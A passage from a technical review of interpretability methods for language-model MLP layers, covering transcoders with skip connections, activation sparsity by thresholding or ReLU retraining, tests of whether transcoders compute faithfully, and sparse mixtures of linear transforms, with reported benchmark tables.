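Google DeepMind (2025) released a much larger set of sparse layers on December 19. It includes transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). The earlier release had transcoders for only one model. Most of the new transcoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100.

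The main architectural change is a skip connection, a matrix $S$ that maps the input directly to the output:

$$\hat{y} = D^{\top}z + S^{\top}x + c.$$

McDougall and colleagues trained each transcoder with and without the skip connection. The connection adds $S^{\top}$ to the Jacobian, which can then have full rank even when only ten features are active. But $S$ is the same for every token, so the active features must still account for all differences in the layer's response between inputs.

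At a given L0, the skip connection reduced the reconstruction error of both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. The group also built attribution graphs for one prompt on the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. With skip connections, fewer features accounted for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction. Part of the improvement may come from having more parameters, since $S$ has one entry for each pair of input and output dimensions.

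The group also changed the training loss. It replaced the fixed penalty for each active feature with a penalty on the squared difference between L0 and a chosen target, and added a penalty for features that are active too often. In SAEs on the residual stream, an aggressive version of this second penalty eliminated all features that were active on more than 10% of tokens. If part of an MLP's output is present on nearly every token, a transcoder trained this way would have to represent it through the skip connection or the fixed vector $c$.

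McDougall and colleagues did not report a new comparison between transcoders and SAEs on MLP outputs, so it remains unclear which of the four explanations is right and whether a skip connection would close the gap.

### Forcing the original units to zero

We could also keep a model's own hidden units and set most of them to zero. Researchers usually do this to make models run faster, since the computer can skip part of the calculation for each unit that is zero. But we can also learn from their experiments how many active units a GELU or gated layer needs.

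The question matters for most current models. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as still the most widely used gated design. Many units in such layers have only a small effect on any given token, which *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) calls effective sparsity.

#### Thresholds without retraining

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *CATS*, applied a threshold to the gates of two SwiGLU models, Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B. They chose what share of the gates should be zero, then set each layer's threshold using the gates' absolute values on 500 samples of text. Gates with absolute values below the threshold become zero, and the others stay unchanged.

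A threshold of about 0.15 produced 70% zeros. A gate with a reading of −3 has a SiLU value of −0.14, so it becomes zero, while a gate with a reading of −1 has a value of −0.27 and stays active. Unlike a ReLU feature, a unit can therefore be active on two separate ranges of readings, one positive and one negative.

The table shows the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, without any retraining.

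| Version | Active units per layer, Mistral-7B | Accuracy | Active units per layer, Llama2-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14,336 | 69.9% | 11,008 | 65.9% |
| 50% zeros | 7,168 | 68.9% | 5,504 | 64.3% |
| 70% zeros | 4,301 | 67.1% | 3,302 | 61.4% |
| 90% zeros | 1,434 | 43.7% | 1,101 | 47.6% |

Setting half of the units to zero lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points. Lee and colleagues also found that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 1.21% for Mistral and 1.06% for Llama at 50% zeros. But accuracy collapses somewhere between 70% and 90% zeros, when each layer still has more than a thousand active units. Random guessing would score about 34% on these tests.

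The rank bound allows for such a collapse but doesn't prove that low rank causes it. Mistral's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so the 4,301 units that remain at 70% zeros could still give the Jacobian full rank. The 1,434 units that remain at 90% zeros can cover at most 35% of the output directions. But removing the other units also changes the output itself, and that alone might explain the loss of accuracy.

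Lee's group also tried replacing SiLU with ReLU. Without retraining, this reduced accuracy to 32.3% for Mistral and 35.3% for Llama, no better than guessing. This might seem odd, since the two functions look so similar, but the difference between them is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) - \mathrm{SiLU}(u) = \frac{|u|}{1 + e^{|u|}},$$

which is never negative. The replacement therefore raises every gate a little, by 0.27 when $u$ is either 1 or −1, and affects thousands of gates at once. The threshold method leaves the larger gates unchanged, and with a threshold of 0.15 no gate changes by more than 0.15.

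#### Retraining with ReLU

A model can recover from a switch to ReLU with enough further training. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) switched Falcon 7B, which has plain GELU layers, and the first Llama 7B, which has SwiGLU layers, to ReLU activations. They then trained both models on another 30 billion tokens. The accuracies below are averages over nine tests.

| Model | Zeros before | Zeros after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
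|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B (GELU) | 1% | 94% | 66.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 7B (SwiGLU) | 0% | 62% | 68.4% | 67.1% |

Some losses were larger than the average. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Falcon's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 69.2%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that further training would narrow the gap, since 30 billion tokens is only about 3% of Llama's original training data.

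The gated model ended up with far fewer zeros, although it lost about as much accuracy. Mirzadeh's group found that the pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training, so the share of zeros depends mostly on how many pre-activations were negative beforehand. The group therefore subtracted a constant before applying ReLU, which raised the share to up to 90% with about the same performance as ordinary ReLU.

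The amount of retraining seems to matter a lot. When Lee's group adjusted only 1% of Mistral's parameters, separately for each of three classification tasks, the ReLU version averaged 71.3%, against 90.7% for the original model. With the same retraining, the threshold method reached 90.2% at 70% zeros and 85.5% at 90% zeros.

More recent work produces the zeros during the original training. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses ReLU gates and an L1 penalty on the hidden units, though it acknowledges that SiLU performs slightly but consistently better. *BitSparse* (2026) found that an average of 92.7% of the hidden units were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses squared ReLU as its activation function. The share barely varied across 256 batches of text, and the lowest batch average was 91.8%.

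These models also show that an MLP layer doesn't need a full-rank Jacobian to be useful. Falcon's hidden layer has four units for each output coordinate, so with 6% of the units active, the Jacobian's rank is at most 24% of the output dimension. The retrained model still performs nearly as well as the original. But retraining let the rest of the model adapt to the sparse layers, whereas a transcoder has to fit into a model trained with dense ones.

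For the same reason, retraining is of limited use for explaining an existing model. It changes the weights, so the active units describe the new model and may not describe the original. Applying a threshold without retraining avoids this problem but leaves thousands of units active in each layer, about a hundred times as many as in a transcoder with $K = 32$. Many of these units may still respond to several unrelated things.

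## Do transcoders compute their outputs the way the MLP does?

A transcoder with $K = 32$ can't copy the thousands of active units in a GELU or gated layer. When its output is accurate, it has found other units that give nearly the same result. We can test how closely it imitates the layer in three ways:

- Compare its output with the MLP's on ordinary text.
- Put it in the model and check whether the predictions stay the same.
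- Change the input and check whether its output changes as the MLP's does.

A transcoder can match the MLP's outputs and preserve the model's predictions but still respond wrongly to changed inputs. It would then mislead a researcher who wants to know what the model would do in other circumstances.

This problem is more serious for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE describes what a vector contains, and any readable set of features that adds up to the vector is a valid description. A transcoder is also supposed to show how the model computed the vector. Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he underappreciated how radical this change was. He also points out that the problem is limited, because each transcoder has to predict the true output of its layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably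 be the same program.

### Replacing every MLP

When the cross-layer transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the test cases. Ameisen and colleagues found that this share rose with the number of features and was higher than with separate transcoders at each layer. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's residual stream, not on one altered by its own errors.

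Similar replacements seem to work better in some image models. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. On three image datasets, the transcoders accounted for 85% to 95% of the variance of the MLP outputs, averaged over layers. Replacing the later MLPs preserved CLIP's accuracy at classifying images, and in some cases improved it. Where accuracy improved, the transcoders weren't computing exactly what the original MLPs did.

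### What error correction hides

Attribution graphs add the transcoder's errors back at each layer, so the corrected model always matches the original on the prompt under study. This match would hold whether or not the transcoder used the same mechanism as the MLP.

Suppose an MLP returns $3x$ for $x \ge 0$, and its transcoder returns $2x$. At $x = 1$ the outputs are 3 and 2, so we add an error term of 1 to the transcoder's output to make them match. If we keep that error term fixed and change $x$ to 2, the MLP returns 6 and the corrected transcoder returns 5. At $x = 0$ they return 0 and 1. Even a transcoder with no active features would match the MLP perfectly at the original input after correction, because the error term would contain the MLP's whole output.

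A more informative measure is therefore how much of the graph depends on error terms. In one example from Ameisen's group, paths without error nodes carried 61% of the influence on the prediction with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with separate transcoders. In another example, the group asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had activated the features for refusing.

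### Addition as a table of special cases

The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good place to compare mechanisms because Ameisen and colleagues could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On "36+59=", one path determines the last digit. One feature on this path is active when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, and it supports answers that end in 5. Another feature does the same for 7 and 8. The transcoder thus represents addition partly as a lookup table, which has 100 ordered pairs of last digits to cover.

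The transcoder's architecture helps explain why it needs a table. A feature's pre-activation is a single dot product, so if each number adds its own separate amount to it, then

$$u(1,4) + u(2,3) = u(1,3) + u(2,4),$$

where $u(a,b)$ is the pre-activation for the sum $a + b$. If both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that is active for 1+4 and 2+3 must therefore also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6. No single feature can detect in one step that two numbers add up to 5.

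A ReLU neuron in the original MLP has the same limitation, but a gated unit doesn't. If we leave out the activation function, a gated unit can compute $(a+b-4)(6-a-b)$. This equals 1 when the sum is 5, 0 when it is 4 or 6, and a negative number for every other whole-number sum.

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark found a more compact representation of numbers, in which a few dimensions track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these dimensions preserved much of the model's accuracy at addition. The remainders could work like positions on a clock, so that adding angles replaces all 100 entries in the table. For example, if the ten digits are placed 36 degrees apart on a circle, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5.

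In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the lookup table accurate in some sense, but say it misses important structure and is very inefficient. They expect that capturing all of a model's computation this way would take an astronomical number of features. The clock may also be an incomplete explanation, because Haiku also uses features for numbers that start with certain digits, such as 95, and these features don't fit the pattern of remainders.

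Olah distinguishes between a description that gets the mechanism wrong and one that is accurate but needlessly complicated. A lookup table that responded to every change in the input as the MLP does might only be needlessly complicated. But a table made of a few active features can give nearly correct outputs and still respond wrongly to small changes in the input, as in the earlier example of 360 features arranged around a circle.

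### Feature splitting and absorption

Lookup tables are related to feature splitting, where a transcoder replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Ameisen's group wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose text about New York should activate a feature for cities, with decoder vector $d_1$, and a feature for New York, with decoder vector $d_2$. If training changes the New York feature's decoder vector to $d_1 + d_2$, that feature can produce the same output alone. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one feature is active instead of two. The general feature then responds to every city except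 New York. A researcher who suppressed it would see no effect on text about New York, and might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat New York as a city.

Smaller transcoders split features less but also capture less of the model's computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

### A toy model of unfaithfulness

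In the case of New York, we can't be sure what the original model does. Olah therefore constructed an example where the correct mechanism is known. The layer to imitate returns the absolute value of each coordinate, which takes two ReLU units per coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The experiment then has three steps:

1. Train a transcoder on random inputs, in which each coordinate is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. With a tanh sparsity penalty, the transcoder learns almost exactly the right units.
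2. Replace 5% of the training inputs with one repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and train again. The layer to imitate stays the same.
3. Examine the new features. One of them now responds specifically to $p$ and writes $p$ to the output, although the original layer has no unit for $p$.

The new feature contributes

$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The correct mechanism uses three active units to compute the output on $p$, whereas the new feature produces it alone. Training also rotates the features for the three separate coordinates so that they are inactive on $p$. Olah found that features like this form only if the data contains a repeated input and the training rewards sparsity. Repeating the input more often or rewarding sparsity more strongly makes them more likely.

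We can see the error by changing the input slightly. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, and suppose that only the new feature is active near $p$. At $p$, the dot product is 3, so the feature returns $(3 - 2)p = p$, which is correct. If we lower the input's first coordinate to 0.9, the feature returns $0.9p$.

| Input (first three coordinates) | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
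| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, while all three transcoder outputs depend on all three inputs. This difference appears in the Jacobians even at $p$, where the outputs are identical.

Real text also contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and famous quotations. A transcoder might learn a special feature for one of these even if the model has no special mechanism for it. But language models memorise some passages, so the feature could also match a real mechanism, and we couldn't tell whether it does from the transcoder's output on the passage.

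#### Matching the Jacobian

Olah tried to prevent the problem by adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

$$\lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that we square all the entries of the matrix and add them up. Calculating whole Jacobians would be extremely expensive. Instead, we can multiply both Jacobians by a random vector and compare the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant factor.

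In the toy model, this removed the feature for $p$, though some of the other features were still slightly rotated. However, a transcoder can still change the Jacobian a lot with little L1 penalty by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias, which is only barely active. The tanh penalty reduces this problem because it is closer to counting active features.

A perfect match might not be desirable. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, the MLP responds strongly in one direction and weakly in nine others. Olah regards the weak responses as a by-product of superposition that a transcoder doesn't need to copy. He calls all these results very preliminary.

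### Shortcuts across layers

A cross-layer transcoder can also differ from the model in the order of its steps, because its early features write directly to the outputs of later MLPs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The inputs $x_1$ to $x_4$ are each 1 or −1. The network checks whether $x_1$ differs from $x_2$ and $x_3$ also differs from $x_4$. Its first layer computes

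$$m_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad m_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - 1),$$

and $m_3$ and $m_4$ in the same way from $x_3$ and $x_4$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 - 1)$. If both pairs differ, two of the intermediate values are 1 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were active. Four first-layer features were each active for one of the four input combinations with a positive answer, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. The resulting circuit computes the answer straight from the inputs, whereas the real network needs the intermediate values. Separate transcoders for each layer also reproduced the outputs perfectly, and their second-layer features read the intermediate values.

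The sparsity penalty encourages these shortcuts because an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. For example, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder vector of length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with vectors of length 1 have a total length of 4. TopK does not penalize length, so a feature can write to extra layers without any penalty.

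There were signs of the same behaviour in real models. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas transcoders without cross-layer connections had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with separate transcoders they were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

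The two methods can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs working with a feature for words about selling. The verb feature was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. When the researchers set the verb feature's activation to a negative value, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching feature, and connected the prediction mainly to individual words in the licence, as though the model had only memorised the text.

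The intervention suggests that the general feature plays a real role, but we don't know the true circuit in Gemma. Separate transcoders could also show intermediate steps that the model doesn't need. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy in their graphs. Features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other over several layers in the graph from separate transcoders, but not in the cross-layer graph. If these interactions also occur in the original model, the shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read because it leaves out part of the mechanism.

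### A model whose true units are known

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested transcoders on a language model in which the correct answer is known for every MLP layer. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 ReLU neurons, but TopK keeps only eight of them active on each token, so the layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors.

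These neurons are also much easier to explain than ordinary ones. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used the description to guess which new examples would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model that predicted text equally well.

The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct $K$. They found the learned vector closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities. The SAE's encoder reads $y$ instead of $x$, so its encoder vectors have no direct counterparts in the original encoder.

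| Measure | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.010 | 0.038 |
| Match with true decoder vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| Match with true encoder vectors | 0.564 | not comparable |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower than the SAE's, and its decoder vectors matched the true ones 52.6% better. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the transcoder having to imitate the layer's function, while an SAE can use features that help reconstruction but have no role in the computation.

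The test may favour the transcoder. The transcoder has the same form as the layer it imitates, so copying the original weights would give it an error of zero. The SAE has to work out from 256 coordinates which eight of 8,192 vectors were added together, and a linear encoder may be unable to do this even with the correct decoder. Korznikov's group repeated the test with other values of $K$ and other rules for selecting features, and the transcoder did better every time. With $K = 4$, the decoder match was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE. But all these transcoders detect each feature with a single dot product, as the true layer does.

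Even under these favourable conditions, the transcoder's vectors matched the true units with an average cosine of only 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would score about 0.24, so the transcoder had learned a lot about the true units, but it had not found them, even though its error was only 1%. The average counts rare and common neurons equally, so the match may be better for the neurons that matter most.

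The test measures how well a transcoder recovers sparse units when they exist, but an ordinary GELU or gated MLP layer may not contain any. It also compared only weights and outputs, and did not test how the transcoder responds to changed inputs.

A second experiment came closer to an ordinary layer. Korznikov's group trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each dense neuron mostly combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. Training a transcoder on this dense layer would test whether it can recover the original sparse neurons. Success would still leave open whether ordinary layers also have sparse units behind their dense neurons.

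### Do interventions have the predicted effects?

The main defence of transcoders is that changing their features in the original model often has the effects that the graphs predict. For example, the 18-layer model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph has one path from the word "sport" and another from Jordan's name. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features on either path, the probability of "basketball" changed a lot, while the features on the other path changed much less. We would expect this if the two paths work in parallel.

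The group also tested many pairs of features. For each pair, it used the graph to calculate the earlier feature's influence on the later one, then removed the earlier feature and measured the change in the later one. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

But some of this agreement is guaranteed. Removing feature $i$ subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the residual stream, and researchers measure feature $j$ by taking the stream's dot product with $e_j$. If nothing else changes, the pre-activation of feature $j$ must fall by $z_i(d_i \cdot e_j)$, the amount the graph predicts. The harder test is whether the MLP layers in between respond as their transcoders do.

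The case studies are also fairly coarse tests. The researchers usually changed several features at once, reversed their activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They mainly checked the direction of the effect, not its exact size. Sometimes a more detailed prediction failed. When they suppressed the features for 6, Haiku answered "36+59=" with 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

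Ameisen's group then made the same change in the corrected replacement model as a whole and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The group suspects this is partly because the replacement model holds the rescaling factors fixed.

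Larger transcoders don't necessarily do better on changed inputs. In the replacement models, the errors in magnitude were worse with larger dictionaries. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of single-layer transcoders with those of the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew. The low rank of a sparse layer's Jacobian limits the match at any size, but it doesn't explain why more features would make the match worse. One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has room for more narrow features, like those for pairs of digits or repeated inputs, which can improve the output on familiar text without responding correctly to changes in the input.

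## What is gained by adding linear maps to the sparse units?

With $K$ active features, a transcoder responds to small changes in its input along at most $K$ directions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, lifted this limit by adding one linear map from the input straight to the output. They called the result a skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = D^{\top}\,\mathrm{TopK}(E^{\top}x + b) + S^{\top}x + c.$$

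The map $S$ has no threshold, so it acts on every token. Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3 use the same kind of map.

At the start of training, $D$ and $S$ are zero and $c$ is the average MLP output, so the layer returns this average for every token. Training then minimises only the squared error.

### What the extra map takes over

Part of an MLP's output may be a linear function of $x$. To reproduce it, features with non-negative activations need an opposite pair for each direction of the linear map, and one feature of each pair is active on almost every token. With $K = 32$, a linear part of rank 32 would use all 32 features allowed per token. A skip map reproduces the linear part without any features. The layer $y = x$ in two dimensions took 360 features to approximate within half a degree, but it needs none if $S$ is the identity matrix.

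The skip map can give the Jacobian full rank, but it cancels when we compare the layer's response at two inputs $x$ and $x'$, because it is the same for both. If $A(x)$ is the set of features active on $x$, the difference between the two Jacobians is

$$\hat{J}(x) - \hat{J}(x') = \sum_{h \in A(x)} d_h e_h^{\top} - \sum_{h \in A(x')} d_h e_h^{\top}.$$

This difference has rank at most $2K$. In a skip transcoder for the smallest GPT-2 with $K = 32$, the response to small changes can therefore differ between two tokens in at most 64 of 768 directions. In the original GELU layer, the difference can have full rank.

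### Loss and interpretability scores

Paulo's group trained SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLP layers of four models, using 8 billion tokens of text for each sparse layer. It also trained plain transcoders on the smallest model, Pythia-160M. To score each feature, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation from 40 examples of weak and strong activations, then used the explanation to judge new examples. In the "fuzzing" test below, it judged whether the highlighted words in a text activated the feature, and guessing would score about 50%. The last three columns give the percentage increase in cross-entropy when the sparse layer replaced the MLP.

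| Model | $K$ | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, plain transcoder | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss rise, SAE | Loss rise, plain transcoder | Loss rise, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
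| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

On Pythia-160M, most of the gain in interpretability came from using a transcoder instead of an SAE, and the skip map added only one to three points. The map had a larger effect on the loss, cutting the rise by 41% at $K = 32$ and by 60% at $K = 64$. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the plain transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests a problem with its training.

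Plain transcoders had earlier done worse than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but a transcoder with a skip map raised the loss by only a third as much as an SAE did. Gated layers therefore don't always favour SAEs. The skip map may not be the reason for the reversal, though, because Paulo and colleagues did not include a plain transcoder in this comparison and used TopK instead of JumpReLU.

Extra parameters explain little of the improvement. For Pythia-160M, $S$ has about 590,000 entries, which is 1.2% of the 50 million weights in a transcoder with 32,768 features. But the skip transcoder uses all of them on every token. A full-rank $S$ is equivalent to 768 linear hidden units that are always active, and L0 doesn't include them. Comparing skip and plain transcoders at the same $K$ therefore favors the skip transcoder.

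The interpretability scores also cover only the features, so they could stay high even if most of the output passed through $S$. Paulo and colleagues did not interpret $S$, but suggested studying it with a singular value decomposition, which would split it into up to 768 rank-one maps, each with one read direction and one write direction. The read directions are always orthogonal to each other, as are the write directions, so the decomposition might not separate concepts whose directions are not orthogonal.

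### Skip maps in attribution graphs

A skip map preserves the fixed weights that make transcoder circuits easy to analyse. Suppose feature $i$ writes $d_i$ to the residual stream and a later MLP layer has the skip map $S$. If we treat the rescaling before the layer as constant and leave it out of the formula, the contribution to a feature $j$ after that layer is

$$z_i\,(d_i + S^{\top}d_i)\cdot e_j.$$

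Everything except $z_i$ is again independent of the input. In the earlier example, the feature for Polish surnames had $d_i = (1,1)$ and the later feature had $e_j = (1,2)$, which gave a weight of 3. If a skip map between them turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,-1)$, it contributes −2, and the total weight falls to 1.

Each feature can thus influence several later MLP outputs through the skip maps in those layers. This is somewhat like a cross-layer transcoder, but it needs far fewer parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether skip transcoders would therefore have the advantages of cross-layer ones. They trained several designs on GPT-2 and built attribution graphs for 260 prompts. The skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones at the same L0, but their replacement scores were generally no better and often worse. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip map helped overall, though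 less than cross-layer connections did.

The group's explanation is that the two measures treat the skip map $S$ differently. The input to a later layer has one part that earlier features explain and another that comes from their errors, and $S$ transforms both. Reconstruction error reflects everything $S$ predicts, while the replacement score counts only the influence that comes from features. A skip map can therefore lower the error by passing on information that no feature explains, and it may also amplify earlier errors.

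Improving the model's predictions didn't help either. The group further trained skip transcoders for GPT-2 to reduce the KL divergence caused by replacing every MLP. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 and the unexplained variance stayed at about 23%, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

These results seem to conflict with those of McDougall and colleagues, who needed fewer features in their graphs when they used skip maps. But their comparison covered a single prompt on Gemma 3 1B, while the GPT-2 transcoders were trained on only 100 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion that Paulo's group used. Barez and colleagues note a similar problem with SAE variants, where lower error at a given sparsity often doesn't improve results on practical tasks.

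### Many maps, few of them active

A skip transcoder has one linear map for all inputs. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead trained a layer with thousands of maps, only a few of which are active on each token. They call it a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t a_t\,U_t V_t x, \qquad a_t = \varphi(e_t \cdot x - b_t).$$

Each transform is an expert, meaning a linear map with a gate that can switch it off. The layer computes its output in three steps:

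1. The gate takes the dot product of $x$ with $e_t$, subtracts the threshold $b_t$ and applies an activation function that can output exact zeros, such as ReLU. The result is the coefficient $a_t$.
2. If $a_t$ is not zero, $V_t$ takes $r$ readings of $x$, and $U_t$ uses them to combine $r$ output vectors. The map $U_t V_t$ therefore has rank at most $r$.
3. The layer multiplies each expert's output by $a_t$ and adds up the results.

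An expert of rank one computes $a_t\,(v_t \cdot x)\,u_t$, which is a gated unit with a sparse gate. An expert of rank $r$ is a group of $r$ such units that share one gate. This makes products easy to compute. Approximating $uv$ to within 0.01 took 20 ReLU units in the earlier construction, but two rank-one experts with opposite gates compute it exactly:

$$uv = \mathrm{ReLU}(u)\,v + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)\,(-v).$$

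Experts could also replace the 100-entry lookup table for adding last digits. Suppose the model places the last digit of each number on its own circle, as in the clock example. One expert is active when the second number ends in 9, and it rotates the first number's position by 324 degrees, which moves 6 to 5. The same rotation works for every first digit, so ten experts of rank two are enough. A single threshold can separate 9 from the other digits, because the position of 9 has a dot product of 1 with itself and at most 0.81 with the others.

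#### The penalty

MOLTs learn to imitate an MLP's output, as transcoders do. The penalty on each expert is its coefficient times the Frobenius norm of its map, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\lambda \sum_t a_t\,\lVert U_t V_t \rVert_F.$$

The norm has the same purpose as the decoder length in the penalty for cross-layer transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues also mention a tanh version.

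The norm penalizes many directions less when they are combined in one expert. For example, a map that passes on 512 directions at strength 1 has a norm of about 22.6. If sixteen experts of rank 32 cover the same directions, each has a norm of about 5.7. Their norms sum to about 90.5, so the penalty is about four times as large at the same coefficient. This helps if the 512 directions belong to one operation, but training could also combine unrelated operations that are often needed on the same tokens, which would make an expert polysemantic.

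#### The rank schedule

Lindsey's group got its best results on Claude 3.5 Haiku with experts of five different ranks. If $x$ and $y$ each have $d$ coordinates, a map of rank $r$ has $2dr$ weights.

| Rank | Number of experts | Weights per map | Weights in all maps of this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | $N$ | $1{,}024d$ | $1{,}024dN$ |
| 256 | $2N$ | $512d$ | $1{,}024dN$ |
| 128 | $4N$ | $256d$ | $1{,}024dN$ |
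| 64 | $8N$ | $128d$ | $1{,}024dN$ |
| 32 | $16N$ | $64d$ | $1{,}024dN$ |

Each time the rank halves, the number of experts doubles, so every rank gets the same number of weights. The gate vectors add at most 1.6% to any row. To make a larger MOLT, the group raised $N$ and kept the proportions fixed. For the same total parameter count, mixing ranks worked better than giving every expert the same rank, but the group had not fully explored the possible schedules.

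### How accurate are MOLTs?

For the main comparison, Lindsey's group trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku at several scales, with equal numbers of parameters. Each step up in scale doubled both the parameters and the training steps, which quadrupled the compute. The largest transcoders had about 10 million features and used 1,024 times as much compute as the smallest.

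At a given L0, even the smallest MOLTs had lower reconstruction error than the largest transcoders, which had 10 million features. If the smallest MOLTs had as many parameters as a transcoder with a thirty-second as many features, they had roughly 3,800 experts. At the largest scales, the transcoders had almost stopped improving while the MOLTs were still improving, though Lindsey and colleagues caution that poor tuning could explain the transcoders' plateau.

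However, L0 understates how much of a MOLT is active. An expert of rank 512 counts as one active unit but has about as many weights as 512 transcoder features. The average rank in the schedule is about 83, so ten experts chosen at random have as many weights as about 830 features. The actual number is probably higher, because high-rank experts tend to be active more often. The comparison does show that MOLTs achieve lower error than transcoders with the same total number of parameters. But at equal L0, a MOLT uses many more parameters on each token than a transcoder does, and an explanation of its output would have to cover them.

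#### Responses to changed inputs

The group also compared Jacobians, using the 18-layer research model instead of Haiku. It flattened each Jacobian into a vector, calculated the cosine similarity between the MLP's vector and the replacement's, and averaged over inputs. At the same L0, the MOLTs matched the MLP substantially better than the transcoders did. The MOLTs' match was also more stable as the layers grew.

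Part of the reason is rank. If the gates use ReLU, the Jacobian of a MOLT is

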